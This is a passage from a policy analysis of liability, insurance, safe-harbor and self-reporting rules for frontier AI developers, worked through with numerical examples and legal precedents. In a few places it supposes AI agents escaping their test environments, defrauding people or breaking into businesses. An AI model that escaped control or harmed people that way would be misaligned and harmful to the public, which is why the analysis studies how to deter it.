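Insurers would struggle to supply enough cover. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. The market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers don't. Trout's employer could benefit from such a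 requirement, although it did not fund the research.

At 6 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost the example developer $120 million a year, six times the fair premium. If the insurer halved that price for companies with the safety measure, the developer would adopt the measure to save $60 million a year. But insurers charge this much because they can't judge the risk, so they are unlikely to know how large a discount the measure justifies. At a fair price, $2 billion of cover is too little for a discount to persuade the developer, as the first table shows, so a specialist insurer would have to refuse cover to developers without the measure.

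### The Price-Anderson system

Insurers would not cover nuclear power plants in the industry's early days either. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance, a fund that reactor owners pay into after an accident, and a limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts.

| Source of money after an accident at a large reactor | Maximum |
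|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Payments of up to $158 million for each of 95 covered reactors | $15.0 billion |
| A surcharge of up to 5 percent on those payments | about $0.8 billion |
| Total, which is also the limit on liability | about $16.3 billion |

If the damage exceeds the limit, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. In return for the limit, reactor owners accept liability for all damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Every other property and liability policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents.

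Owners make the second set of payments only after an accident, so the federal rules in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* require each owner to prove every year that it has the money or credit to pay. If an owner doesn't pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence. The rules also limit payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take seven years, and some victims could wait that long.

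The average site paid about $1.5 million for its private insurance in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3 percent of the amount insured. The largest test came after the Three Mile Island accident, when insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. No accident has yet required payments from the other owners.

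The shared payments compensate victims better than they deter carelessness, because the owner of the failed reactor owes the same $158 million as the other owners, though it also loses the reactor.

If ten AI developers had a similar system, with $500 million of insurance each and shared payments of up to $950 million each, the insurance of the developer responsible and the shared payments from all ten would cover the $10 billion harm. But the safety measure would save the example developer only 0.005 × $1.45 billion, or about $7 million a year, compared with $10 million under ordinary liability. The nuclear industry also has licences, government inspectors and peer inspections between plants.

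### Whether the limit is a subsidy

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because it lowers reactor owners' insurance costs and protects them from the full cost of the worst accidents. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits, and that the system has cost taxpayers little.

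The limit is a subsidy, but a smaller one than the full amount of unpaid damage. Without it, an owner with $5 billion could pay only $5 billion towards a $90 billion accident. The limit lets that owner keep most of its money, while the other owners contribute billions they would not owe under ordinary law. Victims therefore do better after a moderate accident, but may do worse after an enormous one if the owner is rich.

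The subsidy is clearer for reactors under 100 megawatts. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

The nuclear industry still considers the limit on its liability a condition for building new reactors. Frontier AI developers are already building their models without such a limit, so Congress has less reason to offer them one.

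### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes a fund for AI catastrophes. The developer at fault would pay first, and the other frontier developers would have to cover any damages it could not pay. Friedman bases the proposal on state funds that protect a failed insurer's customers by charging the surviving insurers. Riskier developers would pay more, under a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

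Suppose there are five companies like the example developer. If one causes the $10 billion harm and loses its $2 billion, the other four owe the remaining $8 billion, or $2 billion each, which gives every company a reason to care how safe its rivals are.

| Who gains if one company adopts the measure | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|
| The company itself | $10 million |
| Its four rivals | $10 million each, or $40 million in total |
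| All five | $50 million |

The company still saves only $10 million for itself, so shared liability alone does not change its decision. But the five companies now have a reason to agree that they will all adopt the measure, because each would then spend $40 million and save $50 million. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and audits, and sharing safety tools.

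Free riding is the main threat to such a deal. A company gains $40 million a year if it does nothing while the other four adopt the measure, compared with $10 million if it joins them. The companies need a way to punish anyone who cheats. Friedman suggests they could form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, and offer more cover to members that take more precautions. If cover were compulsory, the mutual could also threaten to expel a member.

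The payment formula could help too, but Friedman's suggested factors measure a company's size more than its care. If a company that adopted the measure counted half as much in the formula, the first to adopt it would owe about $1.1 billion after a rival's disaster instead of $2 billion. With four rivals that each have a 1 percent chance of disaster, this would save it about $34 million a year. Together with its own $10 million, that justifies the $40 million cost. The advantage shrinks as rivals adopt the measure, and someone would have to check that each company had actually adopted it.

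Shared liability can also create moral hazard if a company expects its rivals to pay for its mistakes. The simplest protection is to make the company spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. Friedman hesitates to insist on this, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less careful company. Alternatives include treating the rivals' payments as a loan to the company and denying it government grants.

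Cooperation on safety could turn into collusion. Friedman would exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. But companies that meet to discuss tests and release dates could fix prices, or set safety terms that new competitors cannot afford. They would also share an interest in defeating victims' claims. A developer that knew a rival had been careless would have a reason to keep quiet, because it might have to pay part of the damages. Congress could limit the exemption to safety practices, let officials attend the meetings and require companies to report serious dangers they find at a rival.

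Large harms would still exhaust the fund. In the example, one disaster bankrupts all five companies, and the government would face strong pressure to rescue them. Trout suggests that the government could openly act as the last insurer and charge developers for the risks that private insurers refuse. If it covered the $8 billion that the example developer cannot pay, the fair charge would be $80 million a year, or $40 million with the safety measure. That $40 million reduction, added to the company's own $10 million saving, would be enough to change its decision. But officials would have to estimate the risk in advance, the same difficulty that a tax on AI risk would face.

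## Offering legal relief in exchange for safety work

Unlike compulsory insurance and shared funds, which make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, legal relief excuses them from paying for some of it in return for safety work. Legislators like the idea partly because it needs no budget, but victims lose compensation they could otherwise have claimed.

### Five degrees of protection

Suppose a law sets a safety standard, a developer meets it, and someone sues over harm from the developer's model. A safe harbor could help the company in any of five ways, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

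| Form of relief | What the company must prove | What the victim must prove | Outcome if the company met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | that it met the standard | that the company was careless and caused the harm | the judge or jury decides how much the standard counts |
| Rebuttable presumption | that it met the standard | that the company was careless all the same, and caused the harm | the company wins unless the victim's evidence is good enough |
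| Affirmative defence | that it met the standard | carelessness and causation, as usual | the company wins, even if it was careless in some other way |
| Damages cap | that it met the standard | carelessness and causation, as usual | the victim can win, but collects no more than the cap |
| Full immunity | that it qualifies, often before any trial | that an exception applies | the case ends |

A legal presumption that a company was careful can protect it almost completely or hardly at all, depending on what evidence can overturn it. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption changes little. A legislature can strengthen it by requiring unusually clear evidence to overturn it, or by accepting only evidence of fraud.

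The order is rough because a successful affirmative defence leaves the company owing nothing, while a company whose liability is capped at $500 million may still owe that much. But the company may have to go through most of a lawsuit to prove the defence. Immunity often ends a case before the victim's lawyers can demand documents, which saves the company money and may also keep the public from learning what went wrong.

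### What relief is worth to the example developer

Without the safety measure, the example developer expects to pay its victims $20 million a year. If the measure came with full immunity, the developer would expect to pay nothing. It would still turn the offer down, because the $20 million saved is only half the cost of the measure. Immunity accounts for only $10 million of that saving, since the measure would have saved the company the other $10 million anyway.

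Weaker forms are worth less. The success rates in the table are invented, and the relief applies only if the company adopts the measure.

| Relief | How often victims win | Expected yearly payment with the measure | Saving compared with refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | always | $10 million | $10 million |
| Evidence of reasonable care | 9 times in 10 | $9 million | $11 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 5 times in 10 | $5 million | $15 million |
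| Affirmative defence | once in 10 | $1 million | $19 million |
| Damages cap of $500 million | always | $2.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Full immunity | never | nothing | $20 million |

Immunity changes the decision only for companies with between $4 billion and $8 billion to lose. Those with less to lose would still find the measure too expensive, and those with more would buy it even without immunity. A developer with $10 billion to lose would therefore gain $50 million a year for something it was going to do anyway, entirely at its victims' expense.

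Immunity could reduce the average amount of uncompensated harm if it persuaded the company to adopt the measure. Without the measure, a disaster leaves $8 billion of harm uncompensated, or $80 million a year on average. With the measure and immunity, victims would get nothing after a disaster, but disasters would be half as common, so uncompensated harm would average $50 million a year. The public would be better off on average, but the people hurt in a disaster would be worse off. In the example, however, the reward is too small to persuade the company.

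Immunity also removes any reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the developer has adopted the measure and could spend another $3 million a year to cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. This would save society $20 million a year. A company that is still liable would spend the money because doing so would save it $4 million a year, but an immune company would not, because it would save nothing.

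### Precedents in other industries

American legislators have offered relief on very different terms.

| Law | What the company must do | Relief | What victims can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (2002) | get federal approval for an anti-terrorism product and carry the required insurance | liability capped at the insured amount, no punitive damages, and sometimes a strong presumption as well | up to the insured amount, or nothing if the presumption holds |
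| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | follow federal rules on making vaccines and warning of their risks | protection from most lawsuits over side effects | payments from a fund, without proving fault |
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | maintain a written security programme based on a recognised framework | affirmative defence to tort claims over a data breach | nothing if the defence succeeds |
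| Section 230 (1996) | nothing | immunity for most of what users post online | nothing from the website |

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the September 11, 2001, attacks because companies feared that one failure of a security product could ruin them. The Department of Homeland Security reviews whether a product works before granting protection, and the seller must renew the approval after five to eight years. At the higher level of approval, a victim can overturn the presumption that the seller is protected from liability only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

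The department has approved hundreds of products and services, which shows that companies will submit to a review in exchange for protection. It is much less clear whether the program has made anyone safer, and courts have barely tested the law. After a gunman attacked a concert in Las Vegas in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the act protected it because its security contractor had an approval. MGM settled with the victims for about $800 million before any court decided the question.

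The vaccine law followed a wave of lawsuits that had driven manufacturers out of the market. An injured person first claims from a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. Claimants don't have to prove fault, and for injuries on an official list they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused them. They can reject the decision and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

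The vaccine programme also spends less on lawyers. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that 85 percent of damages reach victims through the programme, compared with about half in ordinary tort cases. But every manufacturer pays the same tax however careful it is, so the fund does little to encourage safety. Vaccines are safe because the Food and Drug Administration checks the evidence for each one before anyone can sell it. AI has no equivalent regulator, so copying only the fund and the immunity would leave out that check.

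Ohio's law suits a fast-moving field because companies have a year to comply with each revision of a framework before they lose the defence. Several other states have passed similar laws, but few published court decisions apply them, and nobody has shown that the laws reduced hacking. One possible reason is that victims of data breaches often struggle to prove they lost anything, so companies had little liability to escape.

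Legislators writing AI laws would face the same problem. Relief is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so if victims of the example developer could win only half their cases, immunity would be worth $10 million instead of $20 million. A government that wants to trade relief for safety therefore needs a strong liability rule first. The offer would be more attractive under strict liability, as in the CLAIM Act, than under today's unsettled law.

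Section 230 grants legal relief without conditions. An appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a website keeps its immunity even after someone tells it about a false and damaging post. The law helped online services grow, because a small site could host millions of comments without checking each one. It also protected sites that ignored abuse as fully as those that worked hard to deal with it, and Congress has since found it difficult to add conditions. Section 230 probably does not protect a company from claims over text that its own model writes, though courts have not settled the question.

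### Ball's private governance plan

Ball makes the most detailed proposal for an AI safe harbor. The proposal compares AI developers to phone and electricity companies, which generally are not liable when a customer uses their service to commit a crime. Ball thinks the whole economy will come to depend on AI in the same way. Courts often consider whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and because people use intelligence in everything they do, a developer could foresee almost any misuse in some general sense.

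Ball also worries about how lawsuits work in practice. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, which will often be the model's developer, even if another business was more to blame. Judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, and a single bad ruling could slow American developers in their competition with China.

The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks because AI developers already monitor how people use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a phone company does not listen to calls and cut off the ones that sound like fraud. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards that governance should encourage. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this legal protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, which frontier AI is not.

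Under the plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one, have it check compliance every year, and receive protection from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. No company would have to take part. The protection has important exclusions:

| Situation | Protected? |
|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to steal from strangers | yes |
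| The model escapes during the developer's own tests and defrauds people | no |
| The developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | no |
| The developer broke a consumer protection or civil rights statute | no |

The plan therefore excuses ordinary carelessness about misuse. If the example developer's risk came half from misuse and half from a model escaping its control, certification would cut its expected payment to $5 million a year and make the whole offer worth $15 million.

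Private bodies that compete for clients may do so by being lenient. Ball would therefore let the commission revoke a careless body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer that uses that body. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body with lax clients. But if two or three bodies certified the whole frontier industry, revoking one licence could expose half of it to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate to do that, just as they hesitate to close a company. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and would keep it for serious misconduct, so the commission would also need milder penalties, such as fines for the certifying body.

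Ball would accept several weaker versions. In one, the full protection would cover only harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer would either have no protection or be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

The version with no protection above the threshold is much better for the public. The example developer's $10 billion disaster would be far above the threshold, so the company would keep its $10 million incentive to prevent it. The reward would be relief from everyday claims over scams and break-ins. If those claims cost the developer more than $30 million a year, certification would be worth more than the measure costs, and the company would adopt it. The government would trade relief from small claims for protection against a disaster, but victims of the small harms would still need another source of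 compensation.

### California and Texas

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI systems, and an early version gave certified developers an affirmative defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year. California instead enacted SB 53, which gives developers no such protection.

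Texas has enacted a narrower defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to hurt themselves. A company can escape liability for a violation it finds through its own testing. It can also escape liability for a violation it finds through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the latest version of the generative AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

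The Texas defence rewards companies for looking for their own faults, and its reference to the latest version of NIST's framework keeps the standard up to date. But the defence applies only to cases under that act, which state officials bring, and a victim can still sue for negligence. The framework is a general guide to managing risk, so a company could comply with it without buying the example developer's measure.

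### Easier compliance in Europe

The EU offers an easier relationship with the regulator to companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code sets out ways to meet the AI Act's requirements. Until Europe adopts formal technical standards, signatories can use the code to show that they comply. The European Commission has promised them less paperwork and will focus on whether they follow the code. It also takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

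Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. This suggests that even modest relief attracts companies, though many of them had already published safety policies and may have had little to change. Signing does not make a company immune from fines or affect claims under the Product Liability Directive. The benefit to the example developer is small, because it expects fines of at most $6 million a year if it breaks the AI Act. Even complete protection from fines would be worth no more than that, plus the savings on paperwork.

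### Preemption as a bargain

Federal preemption of state laws is another form of relief, because it spares companies the cost of complying and the risk of a fine. Unlike a safe harbor, which protects only the companies that meet its conditions, preemption usually protects the whole industry, including its most careless members. The public gains from preemption only if Congress replaces the state laws with federal rules that are at least as good.

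The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. House members have since offered several versions of the bargain, and they have given companies less relief each time. (The Senate negotiators' draft would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their laws.)

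| House plan | State laws it would override | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, and fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks | similar duties, plus a federal power to suspend a dangerous model |
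| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | none that are stronger | safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency powers |

The June draft would have preserved victims' right to sue, including under product liability law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Her office described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that federal law would adopt their main requirements and state attorneys general could help enforce them. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

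Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum, because states could no longer respond to new dangers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. The draft would have passed that test on some subjects and failed it on others. It replaced the state laws on catastrophic risk with similar federal duties. But it overrode a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to label generated images, audio and video. It offered only voluntary standards in place of the labelling rule.

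The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state laws to the subjects that the bill itself regulates, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Her office later announced that this had won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. By December, Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

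The introduced version would have been a reasonable trade on penalties alone. It allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasts, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Suppose the example developer spends enough on AI for the bill to cover it, and federal rules require the safety measure. A year of refusal could bring $365 million in fines. If officials catch one violation in five, the expected penalty is $73 million, far more than the $30 million the developer gains by refusing. But the rules might never require the measure. The bill left the minimum requirements for safety plans to a Commerce Department official, who would have had 180 days to write them, so states would have given up their powers before anyone knew what those requirements were.

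The SAFE AI Act avoids that risk. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers would get no relief from stronger state laws, so they have less reason to support the bill. The bill may not need their support if recent incidents have made federal rules popular enough to pass without it.

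### The dispute of September 2026

In public debate in September 2026, people confused two kinds of legal relief. In his September 12 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. The waiver would have protected developers from antitrust cases but not from lawsuits by people their models had harmed.

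Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned a House committee against giving AI companies any liability exemption. He said safety was best assured if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). The following week he told CNBC that the labs had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield", and that the administration would refuse. He added that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

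Bessent was right to reject a general exemption, but Amodei's essay had not asked for one in the passage at issue. There was better evidence that OpenAI wanted one. Wright notes that the company had supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which developers would not be liable for "critical harms" such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The bill would do the reverse of Ball's threshold by protecting developers from the largest claims, where the public most needs them to be careful.

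Bessent's last remark also leaves out the race between developers. A lab can slow down whenever it likes, but in Gan's model its rivals then slow down less than it does, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded to the AI companies' request by saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Giving a personal opinion, he feared that regulation would keep new competitors out and that the exemption would then let the established companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which would allow much more than talks between the companies.

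Ferguson's fear is reasonable, but lawmakers can reduce the risk. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties, for instance, apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so those duties would not keep out a small startup. An antitrust exemption could likewise cover only safety practices.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company did not believe a waiver was necessary and had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Agreeing to delay models is legally riskier than sharing test methods, because customers would get fewer products. The companies had another reason for caution by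 the end of the month, when the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

### Terms for an acceptable bargain

A safe harbor for AI needs a standard that changes as knowledge improves. Ohio's one-year deadline for catching up with a revised standard is too long for an industry that releases several generations of models in that time, so the certifying body should be able to set a shorter one. Even an up-to-date standard gives a company no reason to exceed it, so the protection should stop at a threshold and leave developers liable for the largest harms.

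The safe harbor should not cover recklessness, gross negligence or lying to the certifying body. These exclusions are useful only if victims can find out what the company knew. Courts should therefore be able to order the company to hand over its test results and internal warnings before they decide whether the safe harbor applies.

Relief should also expire unless legislators renew it. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to review how well the bargain was working, while Section 230 has no end date and is now 30 years old. The risk of a deadline is that companies will lobby to keep a benefit they already have. Requiring evidence of fewer or less serious incidents before any renewal would make it harder for that lobbying to succeed.

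Victims should still receive compensation, but paying them uses up most of the reward. The example developer expects to pay $10 million a year under ordinary liability if it adopts the measure. By Ball's figures, about half of that would reach victims. A fund as efficient as the vaccine programme could deliver the same $5 million for about $5.9 million, saving the company about $4 million a year without leaving victims worse off. That would narrow the $30 million gap to about $26 million, which the government would need another instrument to close.

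## Getting companies to report incidents and violations

Self-reporting leniency protects a company that admits something went wrong, unlike a safe harbor, which protects one that meets a standard. Governments need these admissions because the developer is usually the first to know about a problem and sometimes the only one. But companies learn to keep quiet if a regulator punishes everything they report, and they have no reason to avoid violations if it forgives everything.

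### How much to forgive

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator should fine a company that reports its own violation slightly less than the company would expect to pay if it stayed silent. Suppose a company that hides a violation has a 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine. Its expected fine is $20 million, so it will report if the fine for reporting is lower than that. A $19 million fine for reporting would deter violations almost as well, because the company would still pay close to $20 million. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation and may hear about the problem in time to limit the damage.

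Lawsuits complicate this, because a report can give victims the evidence they need. If reporting brings the company $15 million more in civil claims than it would otherwise expect, it will report only for a fine below $5 million. In general, a company reports if

fine for reporting < (probability of detection × fine for hiding) − extra civil claims.

| Chance that officials detect a hidden violation | Expected cost of silence | Fine must be below, with no extra claims | Fine must be below, with $15 million of extra claims |
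|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5 million | $5 million | not even a full pardon is enough |
| 20 percent | $20 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| 40 percent | $40 million | $40 million | $25 million |
| 60 percent | $60 million | $60 million | $45 million |

Leniency can also be too generous. The example developer saves $30 million a year by not adopting the safety measure. Suppose a law requires the measure, officials catch one in five hidden violations, and the fine for hiding a violation is $160 million.

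| Fine for a reported violation | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing and hiding it | Cost of refusing and reporting it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $30 million | $32 million | nothing | refuses and reports |
| $31 million | $30 million | $32 million | $31 million | complies |
| $40 million | $30 million | $32 million | $40 million | complies, but would hide a past violation |

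If the regulator fully pardoned violations that companies report, the developer could refuse the measure every year, report the violation and keep the $30 million. Pardoning a company is safer when it reports an accident it did not choose, provided the regulator can still penalize it for skipping precautions that would have prevented the accident.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that a company knows about its own violation. Jennifer Arlen pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company may monitor itself less if prosecutors can use what it finds. Suppose monitoring costs $3 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a violation that would cost the company $20 million on average if it didn't monitor. Its expected cost without monitoring is $6 million. If it monitors and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $3 million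 plus 30 percent of the fine for a reported violation, so monitoring is worthwhile only if that fine is below $10 million. The regulator can avoid offering such a large discount by requiring monitoring and fining companies that don't do it.

### Aviation safety reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

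The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting reports of such close calls in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database, and sends the reporter a dated receipt.

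A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who files a report within 10 days can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or people who have shown they are not competent to do the job. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

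The system has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will report when they trust whoever receives the information. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents crashes, because aircraft and training also improved over the decades in which flying became much safer, and a voluntary database cannot show how often a problem occurs.

NASA's system protects individuals. Under a separate programme for airlines, the FAA normally waives a fine if the company reports a violation promptly, stops it and fixes the cause. This programme went wrong in 2007, when Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the planes, which made another 1,451 flights before Southwest had them checked. Southwest later paid $7.5 million. Regulators should be lenient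 about past violations that companies report, but should never let them continue.

AI regulators could copy aviation's practice of having one agency collect reports and another punish violations. Anonymity would be harder to copy. One pilot is hard to identify among tens of thousands, but journalists could probably guess which of five frontier developers had lost control of an agent.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy

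The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies leniency since 1995. Its policy divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the rule and an extra amount based on how serious the violation was. The EPA waives all of the extra amount if the company found the violation through a regular audit or a similar system, and 75 percent if the company found the violation another way. The EPA can still collect the money saved, so the example developer would have to pay the $30 million it saved.

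The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. It must also come forward before the government or someone else would have found the problem. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. They also reported more when they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work alongside inspections and would be a poor replacement for them.

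In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention to other companies, and the results suggest they were right to do so. The researchers could not randomly assign companies to report violations, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who were already determined to clean up.

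Companies may also report mainly minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared the violations that companies reported with those that the EPA found itself. The reported violations were typically less serious, and many involved paperwork. The number of reports could likewise mislead an AI regulator, which might receive hundreds about late documents and none about an agent that had escaped its test environment.

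### Antitrust leniency and the race to confess

Every member of a price-fixing cartel knows about the crime, and the Justice Department's leniency policy uses this to get one of them to confess. Since 1993, the first member to confess before an investigation starts has avoided prosecution if it cooperated fully and met the policy's other conditions. The others face heavy fines, and their executives can go to prison.

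The race to confess first makes silence much more expensive. Suppose each member of a cartel faces a $100 million fine, with a 20 percent chance of detection if everyone stays silent. The expected fine is then $20 million. A member that sees a 50 percent chance of another confessing first expects silence to cost 0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $20 million, or $60 million. It will confess even if that brings $15 million in extra civil claims.

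Nathan Miller estimated in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the 1993 leniency policy raised the rate at which officials detected cartels by 62 percent and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59 percent. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller inferred these figures from 20 years of prosecutions. Discoveries jumped soon after the policy began and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. This pattern is good evidence that the policy worked, but the exact percentages depend on Miller's model.

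Most AI incidents involve only one guilty company, so it has no other offender to race against. But its own staff, outside researchers and the businesses that an agent breaks into may also know about the incident. Giving the discount only to a company that reports before any of them would create a similar race.

### Whistleblowers

Employees who report violations to the authorities raise the chance of detection, which makes silence riskier for the company. If whistleblowers raised that chance from 20 to 50 percent in the first example, the expected cost of silence would be $50 million. The company would then report if the fine for a reported violation were below $35 million, even if reporting led to $15 million in extra civil claims.

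The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion. An employee who first reports inside the company has 120 days to go to the commission and still get credit for the date of the internal report, so employees can give their employer a chance to respond without weakening their claim to an award.

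Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. In health care, whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these awards matter.

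California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Large frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law. They must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An engineer outside the safety team may notice the same danger but not have this protection under SB 53.

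Adding whistleblower awards would achieve little while the fines are so small. Even an award of 30 percent of California's $1 million maximum fine would be $300,000, less than many researchers at these companies earn in a year. An employee who owns company shares could lose more than that if the report lowered the share price. If the fine were $100 million, the same percentage would be $30 million, which would be a serious inducement to report.

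### American policy on AI incidents in 2026

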